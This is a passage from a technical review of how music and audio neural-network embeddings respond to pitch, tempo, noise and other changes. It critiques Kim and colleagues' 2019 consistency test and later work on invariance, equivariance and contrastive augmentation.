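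At 30 dB the music has 1,000 times the power of the noise, and at −15 dB the noise has about 32 times the power of the music. Pink noise has equal power in every octave, which makes it sound less hissy than white noise. The bar recording is closer to what a phone might pick up in a noisy room.

MP3 compression discards part of the sound to save space, and lower bit rates discard more. Kim and colleagues list 192 kb/s as the smallest change, but their plot's axis extends to 320 kb/s, which would be an even smaller change.

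The 2019 paper describes its smallest changes as ranging from hardly perceptible to imperceptible, but it relies on earlier work for this because it included no listening test. Sturm had treated a tempo change of 2% as irrelevant, and a pitch change of 25 cents is half the error allowed in a contest for pitch-tracking software. However, a tolerance for software errors doesn't establish what people can hear, and some listeners may well notice a change of 25 cents when they compare two clips directly.

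Some of the programs that made these changes also altered the loudness, which might have moved an embedding and looked like an effect of pitch. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues adjusted each changed clip to match the average loudness of its original, measured using EBU R 128, a European broadcasting standard.

When the noise is heavy, the correction also makes the music itself quieter. At −15 dB, almost all the power in the mixture is noise, so matching the loudness of the original lowers the music by roughly 15 dB.

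### Four networks and a fixed formula

To test the third assumption, Kim and colleagues trained an encoder with the same design separately on four tasks.

| Task | Required output | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The input spectrogram | Million Song Dataset, 71,512 training clips |
| Tagging | Which of 50 common listener tags apply | Million Song Dataset, 71,512 training clips |
| Instrument recognition | The main instrument | IRMAS, 6,705 three-second clips |
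| Singing-voice separation | The vocals without the accompaniment | MUSDB18, 150 full-length songs |

The figures for IRMAS and MUSDB18 include the clips that Kim and colleagues set aside for validation and testing. IRMAS has several clips from some songs, so they kept all clips from a song in the same split to avoid a shortcut like the one repeated artists create in GTZAN.

The input to each network is a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. The encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the grid to detect local patterns. It alternates these filters with steps that shrink the grid, then averages what remains into a vector of 256 numbers. This vector is the embedding that Kim and colleagues test.

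The layers after the encoder depend on the task. For reconstruction, a second network, the decoder, must rebuild the spectrogram from only the 256 numbers. For tagging and instrument recognition, a single layer converts the numbers into probabilities. A clip can have several tags but only one instrument label.

For voice separation, the decoder produces a mask, a grid of values between 0 and 1 that multiplies the spectrogram to keep the vocals and suppress the rest. Skip connections also pass information to the decoder directly from earlier layers of the encoder. The 256 numbers therefore don't have to contain everything needed to separate the voice, which could affect how well their distances describe the clip.

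The comparison between reconstruction and tagging is the cleanest because those two networks were trained on the same collection. The networks for instrument recognition and voice separation were each trained on a different and much smaller collection, so differences involving them may come from the data rather than the task. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements depend on both the data and the task.

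The baseline is a vector of 144 numbers based on MFCCs. Each frame has 24 coefficients plus their first and second derivatives over time, for 72 numbers. The vector contains the mean and standard deviation of each over the whole clip, which gives $24\times 3\times 2=144$. Kim and colleagues found this baseline more consistent than any of the networks, but it had an advantage because both reference distances also use MFCCs.

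### Running the test

The test set has 1,000 excerpts, each about 2 seconds long and from a different clip not used in training. For every setting of every transformation, Kim and colleagues transform all 1,000 excerpts and compare each result with all 1,000 originals. This gives a million distances per setting for each audio distance measure, and another million for each embedding distance measure with each encoder. They pair each of the two audio distances with each of the two embedding distances and report both between-space measures for all four pairs.

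The researchers also measure task performance on original and changed clips using each task's usual score, which is accuracy for instrument recognition and the ratio of wanted signal to distortion for voice separation. This lets them check whether the encoders that perform best also have the most consistent distances.

To summarise the results over many settings, they fit a generalised additive model, a regression that can follow curves as well as straight lines. It includes a smooth curve for how consistency varies with the size of each transformation under each encoder. They use the model to estimate each encoder's average consistency.

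These averages cover clips with loud bar noise as well as clips with a pitch shift of 25 cents, so they depend partly on the range of changes in the experiment. Kim and colleagues therefore also report the smallest changes separately. They don't compare sizes across transformations, because they have no common scale for how large a pitch shift and a burst of noise seem to a listener.

A few details are hard to recover from the paper:

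- **Length of the excerpts.** Each has 128 frames at 22,050 samples per second. The stated overlap of 256 samples between windows of 1,024 would make an excerpt about 4.5 seconds long. If 256 is instead the step from one window to the next, it would be about 1.5 seconds. Neither matches the stated 2 seconds.
- **Layers of the encoder.** The list has six steps that halve the grid, but reducing its shorter side from 128 to 1 takes seven.
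- **Order of cutting and slowing.** If Kim and colleagues cut the excerpts to length after changing the tempo, an excerpt slowed to 30% would contain less than a third of the music in its original. A failure could then mean that the encoder had too little of the music to work with.
- **Settings for SiMPle.** The paper doesn't give the length of the stretches that it compares.

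## What the 2019 test found in four music networks

The four networks outperformed MFCCs on the tasks they were trained for, but MFCCs had the most consistent distances on every measure. The networks' ranking depended on the measure. The tagging network was best at keeping changed clips closest to their own originals, but its distances agreed least with the audio distances. The reconstruction network had the opposite result.

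| Encoder | Within-space consistency (Euclidean) | Between-space rank correlation (dynamic time warping, Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.741 | 0.881 |
| Tagging | 0.671 | 0.080 |
| Instrument recognition | 0.539 | 0.184 |
| Voice separation | 0.331 | 0.181 |
| Reconstruction | 0.170 | 0.209 |

Kim and colleagues estimated these averages over the whole range of changes, from barely audible to severe. The standard errors, all 0.014 or less, indicate how precisely the experiment measured these particular encoders and don't cover how much the scores would vary with other training data.

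### Task performance

To compare the tasks, Kim and colleagues rescaled each task's scores to a common standard deviation. On this scale the networks averaged 0.84 and MFCCs −0.52. The gap was largest for reconstruction, probably because the MFCC vector contains only means and standard deviations over the clip, which omit timing. It was smallest for voice separation, mainly because that network's score fell sharply on changed recordings.

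These averages include the changed clips as well as the originals, so the networks kept their average lead on the tasks even though many of the recordings had heavy noise or large pitch shifts. Even the smallest changes lowered performance somewhat, as in Sturm's experiments, and pitch shifts of 25 cents tended to lower it more than the other small changes did.

### How often changed clips stayed closest to their originals

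In the audio space, almost every clip passed the within-space test after a small change, and fewer passed as the changes grew. Tempo changes were the exception. Dynamic time warping ignores speed, so, as expected, it kept most clips closest to their originals at any tempo. The embeddings showed similar trends, but fewer clips passed. Even the reconstruction network's score of 0.17 is far above chance, which is 0.001 with 1,000 originals.

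The results for the smallest changes are easier to interpret because listeners should barely notice these changes. The median consistency was close to 1 for MFCCs and for the tagging and instrument-recognition networks, so most of the difference between MFCCs and these two networks must come from larger changes. The voice-separation and reconstruction networks did much worse, and often placed a barely changed clip closer to another piece of music than to the original.

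Small pitch shifts caused the most variable results for most of the networks, possibly because the networks' input is detailed enough to show them. A shift of 25 cents changes every frequency by about 1.5%. The input divides the spectrum into steps of about 21.5 Hz, so this shift moves a component at 3,000 Hz by two steps. MFCCs describe only the broad shape of the spectrum, which such a shift hardly alters.

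Between-space agreement adds little to these results. With SiMPle and cosine distance, it was 0.796 for MFCCs, 0.731 for tagging and 0.273 for reconstruction, and it ranked the five encoders in the same order as within-space consistency did. Under severe changes, agreement rose again because nearly every clip failed in both spaces.

Clips that passed in both spaces count equally toward agreement and within-space consistency, so subtracting consistency from agreement cancels them out and gives a minimum for the share of clips that failed in both. For reconstruction, this minimum is about 0.10 (0.273 − 0.17), more than a third of its agreement. The figure is rough because the agreement score uses cosine distance and the consistency score uses Euclidean distance, though Kim and colleagues found similar results with both distances.

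Newer networks can pass a similar test at much larger pitch shifts. *Exploring Musical Roots* (2024) used altered clips to search for the original songs with two networks. CLAP matches sounds to text descriptions, and CLMR learned from altered copies of music clips. After shifts of up to 3 semitones, both found the right song the vast majority of the time. At 12 semitones both did worse, though CLMR did much better than CLAP. CLAP was more robust than CLMR only under strong changes of speed. These success rates can't be compared directly with the 2019 ones, because the rates depend on how many songs are in the collection.

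### Why the ranking reverses

The reversal is possible because the rank correlation leaves out a changed clip's distance to its own original. The distances below, from a changed clip A′ to four originals, show how an encoder can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio space | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Encoder like the tagging network | 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
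| Encoder like the reconstruction network | 5 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

With the first encoder, A′ passes because it is closest to A, but B, C and D are in reverse order, so the rank correlation is −1. With the second, A′ fails because it is closest to B, but the other originals are in the right order, so the correlation is 1. The real networks gave much less extreme results.

Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training tasks. Training on tags rearranges the embedding space by grouping clips that share tags, however different they sound. Slight noise doesn't help to predict a tag like "jazz", so this training does little to make the network encode it. Reconstruction has no labels to pull clips together, so the embedding stays somewhat closer to the layout of the audio space, but the network has to reproduce everything in the spectrogram, including the noise.

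The reconstruction network's correlation of 0.209, which they describe as high, is high only relative to the other networks. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.209 means that two audio distances picked at random come in the same order as the matching embedding distances about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure is about 53% for the tagging network and about 85% for MFCCs. So neither network preserves much of the order, and the reconstruction network is only slightly better than the tagging network.

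The correlation also depends little on the changes. It stayed nearly flat as the changes became more severe, and Kim and colleagues got very similar values using only the unchanged originals. They take this to mean that the layout of the originals carries over to the area around each one. The result also means that the measure mostly compares how the two spaces arrange unchanged music.

This weakens the study's claim that even the smallest changes cause large inconsistencies between the spaces. The spaces were already about as inconsistent before anyone changed a clip. Kim makes a stronger claim in the 2021 thesis, that even a minimal perturbation could "substantially deform the relational structure between data points". The within-space failures of the voice-separation and reconstruction networks support a warning about small changes, but the rank correlations don't.

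Kim and colleagues also propose a general rule that higher-level tasks give higher agreement and lower rank correlation. They rank the tasks from high-level to low-level as tagging, instrument recognition, voice separation and reconstruction. The evidence is thin because it consists of four networks and a ranking that the researchers chose themselves. The two middle networks also don't clearly follow the rule. With dynamic time warping and Euclidean distance, the rank correlation was 0.184 for instrument recognition and 0.181 for voice separation. These are tied given the standard errors of 0.003 and 0.002, whereas the rule predicts a lower value for instrument recognition.

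### What the networks may have learned

Kim and colleagues plotted the embeddings to see where the smallest changes moved the clips. They used t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a flat plot and tries to keep neighbours together. With MFCCs, the changed clips covered the plot in the same way as the originals, but with the reconstruction network, each kind of change produced clusters that covered only part of it. The researchers suggest that the network may treat the changes as important features of the sound.

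A likely reason is that the network had to rebuild a spectrogram in decibels. Suppose one cell of the spectrogram is 60 dB below the loudest cell, and noise 40 dB below the loudest cell is added to both. The quiet cell rises by about 20 dB, while the loudest changes by less than 0.001 dB. A listener might hear no difference, but a network that ignored the noise would make a large error in every quiet cell. Encoding the noise therefore helps the network do this task, although it makes the distances worse for finding similar music.

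The plot doesn't show why so many clips failed the within-space test. If the originals lay on a flat sheet and a change lifted every clip 5 units straight up, the changed clips would form a separate cluster, but each would still be closer to its own original, directly below it, than to any other original. A clip can fail only if it moves in a direction in which the originals differ.

It's also unclear which aspect of a change the clusters reflect. The program that altered the tempo uses a phase vocoder, which can blur sharp attacks such as drum hits, so a network could group the clips by this blurring rather than by tempo. Passing clips through the same program without changing their tempo would distinguish the two explanations, but the study didn't include this control.

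In a later study, *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied four effects, including reverberation and low-pass filtering, to music clips at many strengths. They examined the embeddings from three pretrained networks, OpenL3, PANNs and CLAP. For most combinations of network and effect, they found a single direction along which the clips' positions closely followed the effect's strength. But the clips also moved in many other directions, which differed from clip to clip.

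They also found that for every individual clip, there was a direction in the embedding space along which its altered versions were perfectly ordered by the strength of the effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the embeddings have at least 512 dimensions and a clip altered at a dozen strengths gives only a dozen points. In a space that large, some direction will almost always put a dozen points in any given order, even if the points are random.

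Kim and colleagues also plotted short clips from the voice-separation network's own dataset and found that clips with similarly loud vocals lay near each other. This fits the idea that the task organised the space by the amount of singing. But passages with loud vocals are often loud overall, so the network could have learned a simpler property, total loudness. Comparing clips with equal total loudness but different amounts of singing would help distinguish the two explanations.

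The reconstruction task's score improved as the bar noise got louder, while performance on the other tasks fell. Kim and colleagues explain that the network only has to reproduce its input, and that bar noise is probably simpler than music. At the loudest setting, the network is mostly reproducing the sound of a bar, so the better score doesn't measure how well the embedding describes the music. Reconstruction error depends partly on how hard the input is to reproduce, so comparing errors between clean and noisy recordings can be misleading.

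### The baseline's built-in advantage

Part of the baseline's lead on rank correlation results from the test's design, because the baseline and the reference distances both use MFCCs. Kim and colleagues don't discuss this overlap.

Two perfectly steady sounds of equal length show how strong the effect can be. Every frame of a steady sound has the same coefficients, so dynamic time warping adds up the same difference once per frame. The audio distance is therefore the number of frames times the distance between the two sets of coefficients. Each baseline vector contains the means of the sound's coefficients, and its other entries are zero because nothing varies. The Euclidean distance between the two baseline vectors is thus the audio distance divided by the number of frames. In a collection of such sounds, the rank correlation between the two distances would be exactly 1, regardless of how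 similar the sounds seemed to a listener.

Real music varies over time, which is presumably why the baseline scored 0.881 instead of 1. That score mostly measures how well a summary of the coefficients preserves distances between the full sequences, so it isn't evidence that MFCC distances match what people hear. Because the reference mainly reflects timbre, the networks' distances could still follow something else, such as harmony, despite their low correlations. A reference based on listeners' judgments would avoid this bias toward the baseline.

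The overlap can't explain the MFCC baseline's lead on within-space consistency, because that test uses only distances within the embedding space. MFCCs beat the tagging network there by 0.07, several times the standard errors. But the baseline has a different advantage on this measure because it averages over each clip, and those averages barely change when the music plays faster or slower. This largely protects it against one of the five kinds of change.

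### Tasks, datasets and training times

The networks differed in training time as well as in task and dataset. Kim and colleagues trained the tagging network for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), the reconstruction and instrument recognition networks for 500 each, and the voice separation network for 5,000. They chose the stopping points by hand, when the error on held-out data levelled off or began to rise.

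These differences are reasonable for getting good performance on each task, since a small dataset needs more passes, but they make it hard to say why the voice-separation network was so sensitive. The cause might be the task, the 150-song dataset, the 5,000 passes through its training portion, or the skip connections, which bypass the embedding.

The evidence that the task affects within-space scores is much stronger for reconstruction and tagging, which scored 0.17 and 0.671 despite sharing a dataset. The extra training time for reconstruction could account for some of this gap. Measuring consistency at several points during training would show how much.

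The experiment also didn't include an untrained network with the same layers, so it can't show whether training made the reconstruction network more sensitive to small changes, or whether the architecture was sensitive from the start and training on tags made it less so.

Work on later networks also finds that sensitivity varies between them. In *Exploring How Audio Effects Alter Emotion with Foundation Models* (2025), CLAP embeddings moved a long way as effects such as distortion and delay grew stronger, while those from MERT, a network trained on music, stayed fairly stable. The paper suggests that MERT's musical training is the likely reason, but this is only a guess because the two networks differ in many other ways.

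### Whether embeddings should preserve audio distances

Kim and colleagues call it desirable for distances in the audio space and the embedding space to be "monotonically related", meaning that a larger distance in one always goes with a larger distance in the other. This is a questionable goal for a trained encoder, because if it were fully met, searching by embedding distance would return the same clips in the same order as searching by audio distance. The embedding might be faster to search, but it would add no information about which clips are alike.

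People often train an encoder because they want its distances to differ from acoustic distances. A solo piano and a big band differ greatly in timbre, but a network that tags music should arguably place them near each other if both are playing jazz. For such a network, a rank correlation of 0.08 could mean that training worked. It could also mean that the network learned irrelevant features of the training data, and it's impossible to tell which from the correlation alone.

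A low correlation is a more serious problem if someone uses the tagging network's distances to find music that sounds similar, which is the kind of reuse that worries Kim and colleagues. Even then, it shows only that the embedding distances don't closely track MFCC distances, which are themselves an imperfect measure of how alike two clips sound.

The same objection applies to some of the larger changes in the within-space test. Raising a man's singing by an octave could make it sound more like a woman's. If the tagging network then places the clip closest to a song by a female singer, the test counts an error, even though the new position may better match how the clip now sounds. Averages over the full range of changes combine cases like this with clear mistakes.

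The objection doesn't apply to failures under inaudible changes. If nobody can hear a difference, the meaning of the music hasn't changed either, so no sensible use of the embedding requires the clip to move closer to a different song. The study's most convincing evidence of a fault is therefore the voice-separation and reconstruction networks' results on the smallest changes, although this evidence depends on the untested assumption that listeners wouldn't hear those changes.

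### Kim's advice and the untested remedies

In the 2021 thesis, Kim uses the results to advise people who reuse trained networks. Kim recommends a network trained on a high-level task such as tagging if they expect small disturbances in their recordings, and conventional features such as MFCCs if they expect larger ones.

The first recommendation fits the comparison between tagging and reconstruction, though it rests on very few networks. The second is sound only for some uses. MFCCs had the most consistent distances under large changes, so they may suit a program that matches noisy recordings to their originals. But the networks performed much better on the tasks themselves, averaged over the same changes, so this evidence gives little reason to switch to MFCCs when training a classifier for noisy recordings.

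Kim and colleagues tested only one architecture. They suggest trying others, varying the amount of regularisation (methods that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely), and running the test on adversarial examples. In the thesis, Kim adds that trustworthiness depends on the people who design and use a system, and so calls for user studies too.

Kim and colleagues proposed three ways to make the distances more consistent but tested none of them. One is to remove noise from a recording before encoding it. They note that this may work for simple, known noise but not for changes in pitch or tempo, and that it could leave traces of its own. Some of the networks reacted strongly to very faint noise, so these traces might cause new errors.

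The other two proposals alter the training. A developer could add changed clips to the training data, or add a term to the training objective that penalises the network when a changed clip lands far from its original. For example, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much consistency matters, the objective could be

$$J = J_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_x \left\|E(T(x)) - E(x)\right\|^2$$

With this form, an encoder can reduce the second term merely by shrinking all its vectors, which brings each changed clip closer to its original but also to every other clip. The within-space test would detect this because it compares distances within the same space, so overall scale doesn't affect it. If the developer penalised large changes as heavily as small ones, the encoder might also lose differences that listeners care about.

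Correcting the embeddings after training would take less computation, but Deng and colleagues had little success with it. They estimated the directions in which audio effects moved the embeddings, removed those directions, and trained instrument classifiers on what remained. Some of their methods made the classifiers slightly better in many cases and slightly worse in others, and in most cases the classifiers remained sensitive to the effects.

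## Tests of how embeddings move under pitch, tempo and colour changes

The 2019 test counts an error when a changed clip's embedding is too far from the original's, and one remedy that Kim and colleagues proposed would bring the two closer together. This is the wrong goal for some uses. A DJ, for example, may want a track that resembles the current one but is 10% faster. A program can search for that track only if embeddings move predictably when the tempo changes. Later researchers have therefore tested for this property, called equivariance, as well as for invariance, which means that embeddings stay the same when the input changes.

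Plachouras and colleagues combined the two in a general framework in 2025, with software called synesis. The framework measures four properties of an encoder: informativeness, equivariance, invariance and disentanglement. Each test concerns a factor, a property of the input that a transformation can change. For example, time-stretching a recording changes its speech rate.

### A measure for each property

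Write $z$ for the embedding of an input, $z'$ for the embedding of its transformed version, and $p$ for the size of the transformation.

Informativeness, which ordinary probing also measures, is how well a probe can predict the factor from $z$ alone. The factor might be, for instance, the number of words per second in a clip.

Equivariance has two measures, both of which also use a trained probe $g$. For parameter equivariance, the probe receives both embeddings and has to work out the size of the transformation. Training minimises

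$$\mathcal{L}\left(g(z\oplus z'),\,p\right)$$

where $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end. For representation equivariance, the probe receives the original embedding and the size of the transformation, and has to predict where the embedding will go:

$$\mathcal{L}\left(z',\,g(z,p)\right)$$

An encoder can do well on a test of whether embedding distance tracks the size of a pitch shift, yet badly on a test of whether the shifted clip's embedding can be predicted. Suppose each semitone of upward shift moves every clip's embedding by one unit, but in a random direction that differs from clip to clip. The distance moved would give the size of the shift, but nobody could predict where a new clip's embedding would land.

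Invariance needs no probe. It is the cosine similarity between $z$ and $z'$, measured over a range of transformation sizes.

An embedding is disentangled if changing one factor in the input leaves how it encodes the others intact. In the strict form, each factor has its own coordinate, which is rarely workable outside toy datasets. The practical test is to train a probe to predict one factor, for example hue, then change another, such as the brightness of the images, and measure how much worse the predictions get. Part of any drop may come from the images rather than the encoder, since a brightness change that turns pixels pure white removes their hue before encoding.

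| Input | Transformation | Range | Properties tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Hue shift | −0.5 to 0.5 | Informativeness, equivariance, disentanglement |
| Images | Saturation or brightness shift | −2 to 2 | Informativeness, equivariance, disentanglement |
| Images | JPEG compression | Quality 0 to 100 | Invariance |
| Speech | Time-stretching | Half to double speed | Informativeness, equivariance, disentanglement |
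| Speech | Pitch shift | 12 semitones down to 12 up | Equivariance, disentanglement |
| Speech | White noise | −30 to 50 dB | Equivariance, disentanglement |
| Speech | Reverberation | 0 to 3 seconds | Invariance |

The hue range covers the full colour circle, so shifts of −0.5 and 0.5 produce the same image. A probe that predicts the shift as a single number can't distinguish them, which adds some error regardless of the encoder.

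Plachouras and colleagues tested sixteen image networks on photographs from ImageNet, and eight speech and general audio networks on read English from LibriSpeech. The networks ranged from supervised classifiers to ones that learn by filling in hidden parts of their input. For most tests, the researchers trained two probes, one with a single layer and one with several.

### Similar probe scores and different behaviour

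Speech rate was easiest to predict from Whisper, a speech-recognition network, followed by HuBERT and UniSpeech, two other networks trained on speech. Reverberation moved HuBERT's embeddings considerably more than Whisper's, which stayed close to the originals. Probes could recover the amount of time-stretching or noise from Wav2Vec 2.0's embeddings, but not the size of a pitch shift.

Among the image networks, SimCLR learned from copies of photographs with randomly altered colours, which rewards it for ignoring colour. As expected, probes predicted hue and saturation poorly from its embeddings, although SimCLR was the best network for brightness. It also disentangled brightness from saturation in only one direction, since changing the brightness disrupted predictions of saturation but changing the saturation hardly affected predictions of brightness.

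Plachouras and colleagues conclude from such cases that networks with similar downstream performance can work in substantially different ways. Downstream performance here means predicting simple factors such as hue and speech rate. The results are less direct evidence of whether two networks that transcribe speech or name objects equally well would differ as much, though that seems likely.

Most surprisingly, Plachouras and colleagues found that the networks whose embeddings were most informative about speech rate tended to do worse on representation equivariance, especially under time-stretching. Speech rate was easy to read from these embeddings, but it was hard to predict how they would move when the speed changed. The researchers suggest that an encoder may group clips tightly by speech rate, which helps a probe read the rate but makes the space between groups less smooth. They leave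 testing this explanation to future work.

A simpler explanation is that this measure favours encoders whose embeddings barely move. Suppose doubling the speed of speech turns one encoder's embeddings by only 8 degrees. A probe that just returns the original embedding then scores a cosine similarity of 0.99. Another encoder's embeddings turn by 60 degrees, and its probe predicts the new direction to within 15 degrees. That scores 0.97, even though this probe learned most of the movement and the first learned none of it. An encoder that barely responds to speech rate would also be uninformative about it, so the negative relationship could appear without any difference in smoothness. Reporting the score of the unchanged embedding next to each result would show how much the probe adds. Plachouras and colleagues mention an earlier measure by Devillers and Lefort that compares displacements, because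 ignoring the transformation is otherwise a viable solution.

Some of the differences come from the probes. For three audio networks, the single-layer probe recovered noise levels and pitch shifts better than the larger one. The larger probe can represent everything a single layer can, so its worse score must come from how well it trained or generalised, not from missing information in the embeddings.

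### Which properties neighbours share after contrastive training

SimCLR is an example of contrastive training, in which a network learns from pairs of inputs that belong together instead of from labels. In music, the pair is often two excerpts from the same track. The network has to place them close together and far from everything else in the batch. For an excerpt $i$ with partner $j$, a common form of the loss is

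$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/t)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(s_{ik}/t)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and $t$ is a constant called the temperature. With $t=0.1$, a similarity of 0.9 to the partner, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two other excerpts, the loss is 0.02. If the similarity to the partner drops to 0.6, the loss rises to 0.33.

A network trained to match two excerpts from the same track can use anything they share. Excerpts a few seconds apart nearly always have the same key and tempo, so training encourages the network to place tracks with the same key and tempo near each other, even if this is unintended. Random changes to the excerpts during training, called augmentations, counteract this. For example, if one excerpt plays 20% faster than the other, tempo no longer helps the network match them.

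McCallum, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Data-Augmentation on Local Embedding Properties*, tested how training augmentations affect the embeddings of MULE, an open-source contrastive music network. They continued its training on 1.7 million tracks with different augmentations: time-stretching to between 0.75 and 1.5 times the original, pitch shifts of up to 5 semitones, and filters that removed high or low frequencies. They then looked at each track's nearest neighbours and trained probes on the embeddings.

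| Augmentation | Match of tags with two nearest neighbours (%) | Key probe (%) | Tempo probe (%) | Genre probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original MULE) | 44.1 | 66.7 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| Time-stretching | 48.0 | 67.2 | 54.6 | 77.2 |
| Pitch-shifting | 44.1 | 30.2 | 76.2 | 79.7 |
| Time-stretching and pitch-shifting | 48.1 | 18.5 | 64.1 | 81.0 |
| Filtering | 44.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 75.5 |

Time-stretching greatly reduced how well a probe could predict tempo, and pitch-shifting did the same for key, but neither removed the information entirely. After training with pitch shifts, a probe still identified the pitch correctly 81.2% of the time on a dataset of single notes, down from 89.2% before.

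Which augmentation is better depends on the test. Pitch-shifting scored 79.7% on the genre probe, against 77.2% for time-stretching. But time-stretching improved the tag scores of the nearest neighbours by about 4 points, while pitch-shifting had no effect on them. Choosing by the genre probe would therefore have led to the wrong augmentation for a search engine. The comparison isn't exact, because the genre probe used GTZAN, which has known faults, and the tags came from the Million Song Dataset. The extra training can't explain the gain from time-stretching, since the networks with filtering or pitch-shifting trained for just as long.

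The disagreement may arise because reducing one property's influence on the distance increases the influence of others. McCallum and colleagues found that neighbours agreed slightly more on tempo after pitch-shifting, and notably more on key after time-stretching. Reducing the influence of key may therefore have mostly increased that of tempo, which is a poor guide to a track's tags. Tempo would affect the distance even though a probe could ignore it.

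An encoder for key detection needs the opposite training, which keeps it sensitive to pitch. In *Masked Contrastive Pre-Training Improves Music Audio Key Detection*, Yonay, Hammond and Yang (2026) observe that music networks trained without labels tend to do badly at this task, and find that the design of the training directly affects how sensitive the networks are to pitch. Their contrastive method, which hides parts of the spectrogram, did well.

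### Why distance need not grow with the size of a pitch shift

McCallum and colleagues also shifted the pitch of whole tracks and plotted the cosine distance between the shifted and original embeddings. In the networks trained without pitch-shifting, the distance dipped at the perfect fourth, perfect fifth and octave and peaked at the minor second and diminished fifth, rather than rising steadily with the size of the shift.

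Shared notes are a likely explanation. Moving a tune in C major up a fifth puts it in G major, which has six of the same seven notes. Moving it up a semitone puts it in D-flat major, which has only two of them.

| Interval | Semitones | Notes shared with the original major scale | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor second | 1 | 2 of 7 | Peak |
| Perfect fourth | 5 | 6 of 7 | Dip |
| Diminished fifth | 6 | 2 of 7 | Peak |
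| Perfect fifth | 7 | 6 of 7 | Dip |
| Octave | 12 | 7 of 7 | Dip |

Changing the tempo gave a similar curve, with dips at half and double speed, where many of the beats coincide. Training with the matching augmentation removed the dips from both curves and kept the changed tracks closer to their originals.

These dips are a problem for the 2019 assumption that a larger change should move an embedding further. A shift of 7 semitones is larger than one of 6, but a musician would probably say it leaves the piece in a more closely related key. An encoder that reflects this would score lower on any test that ranks pitch shifts by semitones, so the reference order has to suit the property being tested.

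Some recent tests compare embedding distance with the size of the shift. *Helping Music Co-Creation Agents 'Listen' Well* (2026) scores equivariance by how well a straight line fits a plot of one against the other. *MIDI-RAE-JEPA* (2026) reports that in a network for MIDI files, which store notes instead of sound, the distance rises steadily with the size of a pitch or time shift, although for time it typically levels off. A network that responds to harmony could score worse on such tests than one that responds only to how high or low the notes are.

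A steadily rising distance also doesn't establish equivariance as the formula defines it, because clips could all move by the right amount in unrelated directions. Deng and colleagues saw something like this under audio effects, where many clips each followed a roughly straight path, but in different directions.

### Predicting the movement instead of suppressing it

Time-stretching improved MULE's neighbours but reduced its tempo information. McCallum, Henkel and colleagues (2024), in *Similar but Faster*, got a slightly larger improvement without changing MULE. They trained a small second network, $f(z,\tau)$, to take an embedding $z$ and a stretch factor $\tau$ and predict the embedding that MULE would give the stretched audio. $f$ is a learned version of the $T'$ in the definition of equivariance. Training it requires no labels, because a program can stretch any excerpt and embed the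 result.

To help a DJ find music similar to a query track but at a different tempo, a program can move the track's embedding to that tempo and look up its neighbours. These neighbours matched the wanted tempo and the query's tags about as well as those found when the researchers stretched the audio itself. Both methods did worse at extreme tempos, where suitable music may not exist.

The same function can also make a search ignore tempo. For each query, the program computes 21 embeddings for speeds between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original, then returns the tracks closest to any of them. This raised the match of tags with the two nearest neighbours from 44.1% to 49.4%. Adding random noise to the embeddings instead gave no improvement, and replacing the predicted path with a straight line between its two ends raised the match only to 44.3%. So a small network can learn how tempo changes move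 MULE's embeddings, but the movement is not a fixed step in a fixed direction.

Embeddings don't move regularly in every network. In *Equivariant Music Transformer*, Guo and Dixon (2026) found that standard transformers trained to continue a piece of music give uncorrelated representations to a passage and a transposed or delayed copy of it. Bigger networks and longer training made this worse, which Guo and Dixon take as a sign that the extra capacity goes into memorising absolute patterns. Adding a term for equivariance to the training objective fixed the problem and improved the networks' predictions of what comes next.

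Evidence also suggests that equivariance matters for task performance. Users have to choose which of a network's layers to take embeddings from. *What Makes a Good Layer?* (2026) compared layers of 12 music networks on 15 tasks. Standard label-free measures gave some indication of which layers were good for genre, emotion, tagging and beat tracking, but did not capture properties related to tonality. A measure of equivariance to transposition consistently indicated tonal quality in all the families of networks.

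A different solution is to keep each property in its own part of the embedding. Contrastive networks lose information when they learn to ignore a whole chain of augmentations. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) presents a training method that preserves information about selected augmentations, and one version builds separate subspaces for pitch and tempo. The paper reports better retrieval by these properties without a loss of general quality.

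Subspaces help a search by letting it target one attribute, such as tempo. Suppose track P has the query's tempo but lies 3 units away in the pitch subspace, and track Q has the query's pitch but lies 3 units away in the tempo subspace. Both are 3 units from the query over the whole vector, but a search in the tempo subspace alone finds P.

This works only if the tempo subspace contains little besides tempo. Both 2024 papers on MULE point out that earlier work on musical subspaces had not tested whether the subspaces were independent.

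### What probes and distances can each detect

A good probe score shows that the embedding contains the information and that a classifier of that size can extract it. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the information may be present but need a larger probe to extract it. Plachouras, Alonso-Jiménez and Bogdanov (2023) used *mir_ref*, an earlier framework for music, to test seven encoders with five probes of different sizes. The singer recognition score of NeuralFP, a network for identifying recordings, doubled when a larger probe replaced the linear one, while MERT's score hardly changed. Comparing the two networks with only a linear probe would have understated what NeuralFP's embeddings contain.

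In the same experiments, all the embeddings except MERT and NeuralFP were unsuitable for identifying the pitch class of a single note on a single instrument. The experiments also showed that a network trained to resist noise may not resist it on every task. NeuralFP and CLMR were both trained this way, but under extreme noise they struggled to detect the key of electronic dance music, while two other networks stayed largely stable.

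Distances need no labels and no trained probe, and they are what a search program actually uses. But a single average can hide most of what happened. Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound*, changed recordings of city noise by filtering, reverberation and gain, and measured the effect on two networks in three ways:

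- the average cosine distance between each clip and its changed version
- the change in how a clustering program groups the clips
- Fréchet audio distance, which compares the mean and spread of all the original embeddings with those of all the changed ones

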